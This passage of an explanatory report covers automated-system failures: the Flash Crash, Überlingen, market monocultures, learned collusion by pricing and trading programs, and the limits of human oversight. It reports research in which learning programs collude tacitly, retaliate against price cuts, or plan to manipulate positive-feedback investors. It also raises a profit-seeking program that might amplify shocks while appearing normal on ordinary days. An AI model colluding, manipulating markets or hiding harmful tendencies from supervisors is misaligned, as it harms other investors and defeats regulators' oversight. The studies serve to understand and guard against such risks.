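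An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to interrupt chains of stop orders, which become orders to sell once the price falls to a set level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. If a chain would move the E-mini by more than six points, the matching engine stops making trades, though traders can still add, change or cancel orders. Trading then restarts with an auction. After the pause, the E-mini reopened at about 1,056 points and rose by more than 40. The mutual fund's algorithm kept selling during the recovery and finished at about 2:51.

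Many shares fared worse than the futures. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny. Market makers with a duty to quote prices had placed token bids that they never expected anyone to accept. Once the better bids had gone, orders to sell at any price reached these token bids. By 3:08 most prices had recovered.

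### How a sale can feed on its own volume

A small model shows why the link between volume and selling can be dangerous. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what happened on 6 May.

An algorithm sells a share p of the previous minute's volume. Other people trade B contracts a minute for reasons of their own, and fast traders resell each contract the algorithm sells h times. If the algorithm sells S contracts in a minute, its own sales and the resales add S(1 + h) to the volume. Its sales are steady when

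S = p × [B + S(1 + h)]

which gives

S = pB / (1 − p(1 + h))

The table uses p = 0.09 and B = 10,000. Its last column assumes that the algorithm starts from nothing and has 75,000 contracts to sell.

| Resales per contract (h) | Steady sales per minute | Steady total volume per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 990 | about 11,000 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | about 1,960 | about 21,700 | 40 minutes |
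| 10 | 90,000 | 1,000,000 | 13 minutes |

Outside demand is the same in every row. All the extra volume comes from the algorithm's own sales and the resales that follow, but the algorithm treats it as a sign that the market can absorb more.

Each contract the algorithm sells now causes it to sell p(1 + h) contracts in the next minute. This number is 0.54 at h = 5, so the effect soon dies away, but at h = 10 it is 0.99, and the effect hardly shrinks from one minute to the next. The algorithm would run out of contracts before it reached 90,000 a minute, but by the thirteenth minute it would be selling about 11,000. If h is above about 10.1, sales have no steady level and grow until the order is complete or somebody stops the program.

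The seller can avoid this without knowing what other traders will do. If p were 0.05 instead of 0.09, steady sales at h = 10 would be about 1,100 a minute. A minimum price would also have helped by stopping the algorithm when the market fell too far.

The model leaves out prices and holds h constant. In a real market, a lower price may attract or deter buyers who intend to keep what they buy. So the model shows how one seller and many resellers could produce a runaway sale, but other evidence is needed to establish that this happened.

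### Rival explanations of the crash

The official account convinced only part of the industry. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported doubts among traders soon after the account appeared. CME argued that the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume. Even CFTC Commissioner Bart Chilton said there was "no one culprit" (*Crash Cart*, 2010).

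The best evidence on the fast traders comes from *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), which uses records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side. From more than 15,000 accounts, the paper picks out those that traded constantly but never held much for long, and classes the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for about 34 per cent of all trading on the three days before the crash.

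Together, the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on 6 May or on the days before. Slower market makers held at most 1,500. While prices were falling, long-term investors as a group sold almost 34,000 more contracts than they bought. The high-frequency traders and market makers could absorb only a small part of that, and most of the rest went to traders who were probably selling shares to offset the futures they bought.

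Kirilenko and colleagues compared changes in the fast traders' holdings with changes in the price, second by second. On ordinary days, these traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. This pattern did not change significantly as prices fell in the crash, but the behaviour of the slower market makers did. In a 2014 version of the paper, they had concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

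This finding indicates that the fast traders did not suddenly change their behaviour, but they may still have made the crash worse. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts by accepting whatever bids remained, and the price fell sharply. On a normal day the market absorbs such sales easily. The study covers completed trades but not cancelled orders, so it cannot show who withdrew their bids. The fast traders' share of volume fell to about 29 per cent on 6 May, which does not support the idea that resales dominated the whole day, although they may have dominated the worst few minutes.

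Other researchers blame the division of share trading among many venues. CME Group observed that shares in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the futures began to rise. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in all three, and orders went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. CME had an interest in pointing out that its own market recovered first. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite independent work by Ananth Madhavan, who found that the exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like a company's) that sold at token prices had relatively fragmented trading. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), argue that arbitrage between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down, so buyers in one market no longer supported prices in the other.

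The last suspected contributor to the crash is Navinder Sarao, a futures trader who worked on his own account and was arrested in London in April 2015. American prosecutors said he had used a program to spoof the E-mini market with large sell orders that he meant to cancel. On 6 May 2010 the program ran for more than two hours, with orders worth up to about $200 million at a time. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, which established that he had placed deceptive orders but not how much they contributed to the crash.

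| Explanation | Main evidence | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| One large sale, tied to volume | The seller's position changed more that day than any E-mini trader's had that year | Why prices rose while the algorithm sold its last 40,000 contracts |
| Fast traders' limited capacity | Account records of every E-mini trade | Why so many other buyers left |
| Fragmented share trading | Some shares kept falling after the futures recovered | The fall in the E-mini, which trades on one exchange |
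| Sarao's spoofing | His guilty plea and the size of his orders | Why the steepest fall came after he switched his program off, and why his orders on other days caused no crash |

The explanations mostly concern different stages, so several can be true. The large sale and the intermediaries' limited capacity best explain the fall in futures prices, and fragmentation best explains the absurd share prices. Spoofing may have added to the pressure earlier in the afternoon, but of the four explanations it has the weakest case for being the main cause.

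### When caution spreads

Some firms stopped trading during the crash because the data they received failed their own safety checks. A high-speed trading firm buys data directly from each exchange and compares it with a slower public feed. If the two disagree, the firm may be trading on false prices, so its program pauses. On 6 May, the New York Stock Exchange's direct feeds were late by an average of about 0.008 seconds, but its data for the public feed was more than 20 seconds late for some shares. Many firms' programs detected the mismatch and stopped trading, which left fewer buyers in a falling market.

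The delay was a technical failure, but the firms' systems responded as their designers intended, by pausing trading. The CFTC and SEC staffs thought these pauses did not play a dominant role in the fall, though Min and Borch report that other researchers disagree. Nobody has measured how much of the fall the pauses caused, but the mechanism is clear. A firm that stops trading because its data is doubtful protects itself and does little harm to others, but when hundreds stop at once, their absence can do more damage than the bad data would have done.

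Stop-loss orders, which investors use to limit losses, work in a similar way. They stay hidden until the price triggers them, so nobody can tell how many are set just below the current price or how far the first sale might push the price down.

Cryptocurrency exchanges make a version of this rule compulsory for customers who trade with borrowed money. Suppose a customer puts up $10, borrows $90 and buys $100 worth of bitcoin. A 10 per cent fall would wipe out the customer's $10, and any further fall would leave the lender short. The exchange's software therefore liquidates the holding, selling the bitcoin before the price has fallen that far. The sale pushes the price down towards the level at which the software will sell the next customer's bitcoin.

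On 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese goods, exchanges liquidated positions worth about $19 billion within a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. This figure measures the size of the positions, not the customers' losses. If every customer had borrowed as heavily as the one in the example, together they would have put up about $1.9 billion of their own money. The true total of liquidations may have been higher, because CoinGlass's count depends on what exchanges choose to publish.

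Some exchanges also closed profitable positions when the losing side could no longer pay. This protected the exchanges but hurt traders who had balanced one bet against another and now held only the losing one. Unlike the Flash Crash, the fall began with real news, so prices would have dropped even if nobody had borrowed. The liquidations probably made the drop deeper and faster, but the $19 billion figure does not measure how much.

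### Two instructions over Überlingen

Air traffic control had a deadly interaction failure on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace controlled from Zurich. The controller noticed late and, about 43 seconds before the aircraft would have met, told the Russian crew to descend.

Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance system TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew obeyed. The Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction to descend because he did not know what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

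Either instruction could have prevented the collision on its own. The Russian aircraft would have passed above the other if both crews had obeyed TCAS, and probably below it if TCAS had issued no instruction. The danger came from two coordinators issuing instructions without access to each other's decisions.

But not everything that night worked as designed. One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance had switched off the visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens but could not get through. German investigators blamed the late warning and the Russian crew's decision to keep descending, but also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian crew's manual could be read as giving the controller priority over TCAS.

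In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, explicitly required pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. Always putting the controller first would also have removed the contradiction in principle, but putting TCAS first is better because it instructs both crews at once and updates its measurements about every second, while a controller has to speak to each crew in turn. The rule shows that people can sometimes fix an interaction failure without changing either system, by deciding in advance which one takes precedence.

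A market has no equally simple remedy, because no rule of precedence can tell thousands of competing trading programs what to do.

### How one trading firm tries to stay reliable

Some researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and fire services, which do dangerous work for long periods with few serious accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe identified five habits that these organisations share. Staff look for and report small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations and prepare to recover from surprises. In an emergency, the person who knows most makes the decision, regardless of rank.

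Min and Borch looked for these habits at Tyler Capital, a London trading firm with about 50 staff. Since 2014 it had traded only with machine-learning models, which derive their strategies from data. The researchers visited three times, interviewed 18 people there and read 324 pages of internal documents, including incident reports.

In February 2017, a ship dragged its anchor across both transatlantic cables that linked the firm to its trading computer near Chicago. The network company had laid the cables far apart so that one accident would not cut both. The computer went on trading normally, but staff in London lost their fast view of its orders and switched to a slower monitoring tool provided by the exchange. The head of trading decided that this was not good enough and used the kill switch, which stops a firm's trading and cancels its outstanding orders.

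Other trading firms routinely use a kill switch when they are losing too much money. Tyler Capital used its kill switch when it had lost no money but could no longer watch its trading closely. After the connection returned about 12 hours later, staff checked every order, kept a backup network running for another 12 hours and reviewed how they had handled the incident.

In 2018, the trading firm also hired an American law firm to run a simulated disaster in which several of the trading firm's strategies interacted badly and set off a market panic while its monitoring was defective. Staff had to relax some of the trading system's controls to make this possible. They then answered the kind of questions a regulator would ask. The lawyers judged the protections "extremely strong", but the trading firm still tightened some monitoring procedures as a result of the exercise.

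Most firms that Min and Borch interviewed took some precautions, typically testing strategies on past data, increasing trade sizes gradually and having kill switches. But Min and Borch believe Tyler Capital had gone further than most. The firm let them use its name, which few trading firms do, and it hoped to set an example for the industry. A careless firm would have had less reason to invite them in. The case shows that a trading firm can work this way, but not how many do or whether such firms have fewer accidents.

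The cable incident also shows that careful people may be too slow to stop an automated failure. The firm's response took almost 30 minutes from when staff learned of the problem. The delay did no harm because nothing was going wrong with the trades, and staff would probably have acted faster in a real emergency. But Knight Capital's router did its damage in 45 minutes, and the E-mini's final plunge took half a second.

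### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable because designers can test each part and many pairs of parts, but not every sequence that could arise in a large system. Tight coupling then leaves operators too little time to understand a sequence they have never seen. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest, and people may take more risks when they trust it. Perrow concluded that society should give up some technologies, and he wanted the United States to close all its nuclear power stations.

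The high-reliability researchers reply that good organisations catch small problems before they combine into large ones. Their evidence comes largely from public bodies that face little competition. An aircraft carrier doesn't lose business to a rival when it suspends flights to check its equipment, whereas a trading firm gives up income every minute it is out of the market. The researchers also chose organisations with good records, so their studies cannot show how many others had the same habits but still suffered an accident.

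Perrow's claim is also difficult to test. Every accident seems to confirm it, and a long period without one may mean only that it has not happened yet. Perrow did not apply the theory to every disaster, however, and denied that the 2008 financial crisis was a normal accident, because he thought wrongdoing by financiers had caused it.

The Flash Crash partly tests Perrow's claims about safety devices. The New York Stock Exchange's slowdowns may have worsened the fall on other venues, as he would have predicted. The pause in Chicago came just before the recovery. It could stop all trading in the E-mini at once, because the contract trades on only one exchange, and it gave people and programs five seconds to place new bids. Prices might have recovered anyway, so this single case is only suggestive. If the pause did help, that would also fit his theory, because a pause loosens the tight coupling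 that he considered half of the danger.

Some crashes of this kind are therefore probably unavoidable while markets remain so fast and so closely linked, but their size and length are not fixed. Min and Borch recommend combining careful habits inside firms with market-wide rules, because even careful firms could all withdraw from the market at once.

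## Algorithms that learn to act alike or to collude

Programs owned by competing firms can move a market together even if nobody connects them or tells them to cooperate. They may act alike because they receive the same information. If a central bank unexpectedly raises interest rates, programs with different designs will sell bonds within moments. This is usually the right decision because the bonds are now worth less.

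Programs may also act alike because they share a model, such as the same software trained on the same data. They can then all misread the same news. Researchers call this a model monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Similarly, Britain's two flight-plan computers stopped one after the other in 2023 because both ran the same software.

In collusion, by contrast, each program holds back from competing because its past attempts to compete have earned poor profits. The programs need not do the same thing at the same moment, and the usual harm is a lasting rise in prices or trading costs, not a sudden crash. Economists call this tacit collusion when the competitors never communicate.

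An experimenter could tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. Giving the programs different data would reduce any similarity that came from common information. Replacing one program with a different design, but keeping the data the same, would reveal similarity that came from a shared model. To test for collusion, the experimenter could force one program to undercut the others and see whether they retaliate. A regulator can rarely run these tests in a live market and has to infer the cause from the orders.

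### Why a little likeness matters

Suppose that N traders each place one order a day, which may be to buy or to sell, and that each trader's orders vary around zero with a standard deviation of s. The correlation r measures how closely any two traders' orders move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. The standard deviation of all the orders added together is

s × √(N(1 + (N − 1)r))

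The formula comes from adding variances (squared standard deviations). Each trader contributes s², and each trader's correlation with each of the others contributes rs². With 100 traders, there are 100 s² terms and 9,900 rs² terms, so even a small correlation can make up most of the total.

| Correlation (r) | Spread of the total, 100 traders | Spread of the total, 1,000 traders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10s | about 32s |
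| 0.1 | about 33s | about 318s |
| 0.5 | about 71s | about 707s |

Unrelated orders mostly cancel out. A correlation of 0.1 is hard to notice between any two traders, because one trader's orders explain only 1 per cent of the variation in the other's. Yet it makes the total of 100 traders' orders vary as much as the total of 1,090 unrelated traders' orders. The effect grows with the number of traders. Going from 100 to 1,000 traders roughly triples the standard deviation of the total if their orders are unrelated, but multiplies it by almost ten if the correlation is 0.1.

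The formula assumes that the correlation is constant. In a crisis it tends to rise, as it did in the Flash Crash, when many firms' programs stopped trading for the same reason. A figure measured on calm days is therefore likely to be too low. How far prices then move depends on whether anyone is willing to take the other side of the trades.

### Drivers who follow the same advice

Traffic researchers described a similar problem before most drivers had navigation devices. In *Dynamic network models and driver information systems* (1991), Moshe Ben-Akiva, André de Palma and Isam Kaysi warned that better information could make congestion worse in two ways. Concentration happens when information makes drivers' views of the roads more alike, so that people who would have taken different routes choose the same one. Overreaction happens when so many drivers respond to a report of congestion that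 they move the congestion to another road.

Suppose 2,000 drivers can use either of two roads, and each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. At first 1,200 drivers choose road A, which takes 22 minutes, and 800 choose road B, which takes 18. If 200 drivers switched from A to B, both roads would take 20 minutes. If instead 800 of the drivers heading for A follow an app that recommends the faster road, B will have 1,600 cars and take 26 minutes, while A will take 14. The drivers who followed the advice will each lose four minutes, and the average journey will rise from 20.4 minutes to 23.6. If the app then sends them all back to A, the congestion will move back too.

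An app can avoid this by predicting the effect of its own advice and sending only some of its users to B. It then acts as a central coordinator and must select which drivers get the faster road. It also needs an estimate of how many drivers will follow its advice, and it has no access to rival apps' recommendations.

More recent evidence comes mainly from simulation. In *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024), Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues varied the share of simulated drivers who followed navigation services. As the share grew, drivers used a narrower range of routes and traffic gathered on fewer roads. The services could reduce carbon dioxide emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit shrank or disappeared once use passed a threshold that varied by city and service.

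Complaints from residents suggest that real apps also redirect many drivers at once. In 2018 the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at busy times because apps were sending commuters through them. But crowded side streets do not prove that the advice failed, because the diversions may have shortened journeys overall while making things worse for residents. Researchers would need the companies' routing records to find out whether they did, and these are mostly private.

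### Whether trading programs will share a model

In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave an economic reason to expect a monoculture in trading. If a program based on a neural network earns more than human traders, investors will move their money to it and the humans will leave the market. Once firms agree on the best way to build such a program, they have little reason to pay for a different one. Human traders can each take in only part of the available information, and Hall thinks this limitation helps keep markets diverse.

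He had seen something similar as a young trader in the 1990s, when banks and funds hired mathematicians to look for the same kinds of mispricing. The most admired of these funds, Long-Term Capital Management, almost collapsed in 1998, and the US Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

Hall called his expectation an intuition and accepted that programs might stay diverse if they used different data, settings or time horizons. Competition also encourages diversity, because a strategy becomes less profitable when everyone follows it, which rewards a firm for finding another. But Hall pointed out that firms may respond to shrinking profits by borrowing more to make the same trades bigger, which leaves them more exposed when conditions change.

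Financial firms already buy many of their models from the same suppliers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the three largest companies selling access to AI models accounted for 54 per cent of the supplier relationships that British financial firms reported. This figure doesn't measure how firms use the models. Two firms can give the same model different data and instructions, or use it only to write emails.

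### How pricing programs learn to collude

In the best-known experiment on learned collusion, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello simulated two firms selling competing products (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020). Each firm's program chose one of 15 prices in each period. It had access only to the two firms' prices from the previous period, could not send messages and had no instruction to cooperate.

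The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table with an estimate of how much profit every price would bring in every situation. With 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 choices, that made 3,375 estimates. After each period, the program updated one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

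The learning rate α sets how much each new result changes the program's estimates. The discount factor δ, which was 0.95 in the main experiment, sets how much weight later profits get. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimated value, but sometimes it picked one at random to learn, and these random choices became less frequent over time.

Collusion can develop from this rule in a few steps:

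1. Both programs start by choosing mostly at random, and their estimates are poor.
2. One program undercuts the other and earns more for a period. The other then lowers its price too, and both earn less for a while.
3. The δ term carries these lower profits back into the first program's estimate for undercutting, which falls.
4. As random choices become rare, both programs settle on high prices and respond to any cut with cuts of their own.

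Calvano and his colleagues measured collusion by placing the average profit between two benchmarks:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means the firms compete normally, and a Δ of 1 means they earn as much as if a single owner set both prices. In the main experiment, each firm would earn about 0.223 per period under competition and 0.337 under monopoly. The programs typically reached a Δ between 0.7 and 0.9. At a Δ of 0.85, each firm earns about 0.32.

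High prices alone would not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn to compete. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period after learning had finished. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then rose back to roughly their earlier levels. In most cases the first firm lost more from this response than it had gained from its own cut, which is good evidence that the programs had learned to retaliate.

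### Collusion among simulated traders

Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji applied the same idea to a financial market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated speculators know what an asset is worth and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. Other investors trade for unrelated reasons, which adds noise to the price. If the asset is cheap, every speculator can profit by buying, but the more they buy together, the faster the price rises and the less each earns. Here collusion means that each speculator buys less than it would if they competed. Dou and his colleagues also compared the speculators' profits with competitive and cartel benchmarks.

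Hall summarised the results in his 2024 speech. In some conditions, the speculators earned almost as much as a full cartel would. Prices then contained less information about the asset's value, and the market became less liquid, so other investors bore the cost.

The speculating programs earned these profits in two ways. When there was little noise, an unusual price showed that someone had traded too much, and the programs learned to respond by trading aggressively. When there was a lot of noise, the price revealed too little for this to work, but the programs became overcautious. If a large order lost money through bad luck, the program lowered its estimate of the profit from large orders and stopped placing them, so it never learned that they were usually profitable. Because all the programs made this mistake, they competed less and all earned more.

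Regulators would find this second route difficult to police, because there is no retaliation to find and each program is only trading less than it should. A rule against coordinated behaviour would not obviously cover programs that had all learned the same mistaken strategy.

Dou and Goldstein have since studied programs that plan, which generally means working out the effects of several moves before making the first. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports that, in their research, informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback investors", who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. A 1990 paper by De Long, Shleifer and colleagues showed how a speculator can profit from such investors. The speculator buys early and pushes up the price, the rise attracts these investors, and the speculator sells to them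 at a still higher price. A program that can plan might work out this strategy without first finding it by chance.

That would be more dangerous to a market than restraint, because it would push prices away from what assets are worth. Hall had raised a related possibility in 2024. A program rewarded only for profit might learn that it earns most in unstable markets and start making shocks worse. It might show no sign of this on an ordinary day.

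### A run on a simulated fund

Learning from bad luck can also hurt the programs that do it. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early. An investor who withdraws gets 1. To pay that, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, because selling in a hurry is costly. If W investors withdraw, each one who stays gets

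(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of the economy. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody withdraws but only about 0.79 if 29 others do. Investors therefore face a coordination problem, since everyone staying and everyone withdrawing are both stable outcomes. Below 0.5, an investor should withdraw whatever the others do, and above about 0.77, an investor should stay.

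The researchers first gave the decisions to Q-learning programs, which played the game 500,000 times in each of 25 runs. The programs coordinated very closely, all withdrawing when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher.

The researchers then changed the fund's payout so that it doubled its assets with probability θ and otherwise lost everything. The average return was the same, so investors who cared only about averages had no reason to change their decisions. But the Q-learning programs now withdrew far more often, even in strong economies where staying was better whatever the others did.

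This happens because the learning rule kept 90 per cent of the old estimate and added 10 per cent of the latest payoff. If a program at θ = 0.6 correctly estimates that staying is worth 1.20, one default lowers the estimate to 1.08, and a second in a row lowers it to 0.97, less than the certain 1 from withdrawing. The program will then stay only when it experiments, and it experiments less and less, so it may never correct the mistake. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too.

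Dou's speculators in the noisy market made a similar mistake. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the working paper's researchers, calls collusion a "win-win" for the programs and the rush to withdraw a "lose-lose". Whether excessive caution is profitable depends on the market, so a firm cannot judge a learning rule by its results in one setting.

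Anand and colleagues then replaced the Q-learning programs with 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, a large language model. Each copy received the same description of the game and made one decision. All of them withdrew in weak economies and stayed in strong ones, and the risk of default made almost no difference. In economies of middling strength, some copies predicted that the others would stay, and stayed too. Other copies treated the rest as equally likely to stay or withdraw, or planned for the worst case, and withdrew.

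Identical models with identical instructions acted differently where the problem had two reasonable answers, which is evidence against the simplest fear about monoculture. But when the researchers gave each copy a slightly different private estimate of the economy, all the copies reasoned the same way. Each expected the others to withdraw if their estimates fell below a threshold. At θ = 0.55, 14 copies stayed and 16 withdrew only because their estimates differed. The shared reasoning was sound in this game, but copies could presumably also share a mistaken rule.

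The comparison between the two kinds of program is not quite fair because the language models received the formula for the payoffs, while the Q-learning programs had to discover the payoffs by trial and error. The paper attributes the differences to the programs' design, but some may come from the information each program was given. The account of the models' beliefs also depends on a second language model's interpretation of their written reasoning, and that reasoning may not fully reflect how they reached their decisions.

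### How far the simulations apply to real markets

Q-learning takes a long time to produce collusion. In a typical version of Calvano's experiment, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. That would take 97 years at one price change an hour but ten days at one a second, so slow learning is a much weaker reason to doubt that collusion would arise in trading than in shops. A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, but the simulated rivals might behave differently from the real ones. Few firms would let a program learn in the market instead by making hundreds of thousands of random trades with real money.

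Language models may need less practice to collude. Anand and colleagues cite experiments by Sara Fish and others in which pricing programs built on language models also learned to do so.

Real markets also have more participants and change more often. In Calvano's simulation, Δ fell from about 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Four firms still colluded considerably, but the decline suggests that collusion would be harder in a market with hundreds of traders. The experiments also kept the same competitors throughout, all using the same kind of program under mostly unchanging conditions. A real firm may update its software or leave the market before its rivals have learned anything about it.

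It is unclear how many trading firms use programs that learn from their own profits. Anand and colleagues describe Q-learning as already widely used in algorithmic trading. But a survey by the Dutch financial regulator, cited by Hall, found that firms trading with their own money mostly used simpler statistical methods to predict prices. A program that only predicts prices cannot learn that restraint raises profits, though firms can still act alike if their predictions are similar.

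The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Assad, Clark and colleagues, found that where two or three stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. We would expect this if the programs had learned not to compete. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices, and they could not examine the programs. Comparable evidence from financial markets is scarce, partly because researchers face the same anonymous order data that limited MacKenzie's study.

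### How near the Bank of England thinks the risk is

In his 2024 speech, Hall said he was describing possible future risks, not anything he saw in the market. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee much the same in October 2025, though the Bank was watching for herding.

The Bank's warnings became more urgent in 2026. In April, after the committee accused it of waiting to see what happened, the Bank replied that it was already running simulations and would focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned in a speech, *Agents of change* (2026), of a "market meltdown" if AI agents all responded to the same signal in the same way (The Next Web, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*,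 2026). The Bank began to explore market-wide ways of stopping such agents. In November, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

These warnings were about what agents could do. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee, in its own assessment that month, considered the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions still limited. The committee wanted safeguards to grow along with the agents' authority. It was also concerned that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to react, even if every agent worked as intended.

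A survey published in October by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority supports the view that use is limited. Of the firms that answered in full, 80 per cent used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy. By Lewis Silkin's count, fewer than a tenth expected agents to make high-impact decisions such as executing trades, even with planned uses included.

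But only 105 firms gave full answers, so 2 per cent is about two firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The answers about agents also provide little evidence about older trading programs that learn, which are closer to those in the collusion experiments, or about private investors who let an agent trade for them. The Bank's judgement is therefore well supported for AI agents at the firms it surveyed, but less so for learning algorithms in general.

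The Bank is now working with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, on Project Logos, which studies AI agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets. In 2024, Hall called for firms to test their programs alongside others in this way and to look for any hidden tendency to make shocks worse. A firm can do only part of this alone because it does not have its rivals' programs. A regulator could in principle ask every firm for its programs and then run them together.

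## What human supervisors can and cannot do

People were on duty during almost every failure described so far, but many of them could do little to help. A supervisor can correct a machine only by meeting five conditions:

- noticing that something is wrong
- understanding what it is
- having time to act
- having the authority to act
- having a better action available than letting the machine carry on

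Human supervisors must notice a fault, understand it, have time to respond and have a safe action available. Lacking any one of these is enough for oversight to fail. Knight Capital's staff overlooked the emailed error messages and had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. In 2023 NATS's engineers spent hours restarting the flight-plan program without understanding why it kept stopping. Nobody had time to respond to the half-second plunge in the E-mini. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, includes airbags and pacemakers among the systems that act too fast for people to intervene, so people can make them safe only through design, testing and later study of their performance. A controller who loses radar and radio has no good action left, because aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

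### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the people who run industrial plants from control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make an operator's job harder while appearing to take most of it away. Her argument has five premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
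2. Takeovers come at bad moments. Something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and fewer distractions.
3. Skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched for years may be a beginner again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often.
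4. A good decision depends on knowing the current state of the process, and that takes time to learn. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift for this purpose. Anyone who takes over suddenly has to act without it.
5. Watching is not an easy job either. Attention drops when little happens. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, that person cannot check each decision as the computer makes it.

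Automation therefore leaves people to handle the hardest situations while removing the practice that prepared them. The problem grows as the machine becomes more reliable, because its supervisors have fewer chances to learn. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a worry that the supervisors of her day were relying on skills they had gained by running their plants by hand, which the next generation would never acquire.

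She proposed several remedies. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, much as the New York Stock Exchange's floor staff still run daily auctions, or practise on a simulator. The system should shut itself down where stopping does little harm. Where a failure takes only seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, and if engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Trainers cannot use simulators to rehearse a fault that nobody has imagined, so for such faults they can only teach general ways of working out what is wrong.

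### What the experiments found

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. She relied on experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who began studying the problem during the Second World War because radar operators were missing targets. His volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and were asked to press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and a little over a quarter after that. This decline is serious if one missed signal can cause an accident, but it is smaller than Bainbridge's claim suggests, and most of it came early.

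Air traffic studies have found a similar weakness in professionals. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers a simulated sector and a program that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the program was reliable, the controllers performed better and found the work less demanding. But when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the program.

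Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured it with students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. Students with the aid detected 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without it detected 97 per cent of the same events. Some students also followed the aid's wrong advice when correct instruments in front of them contradicted it.

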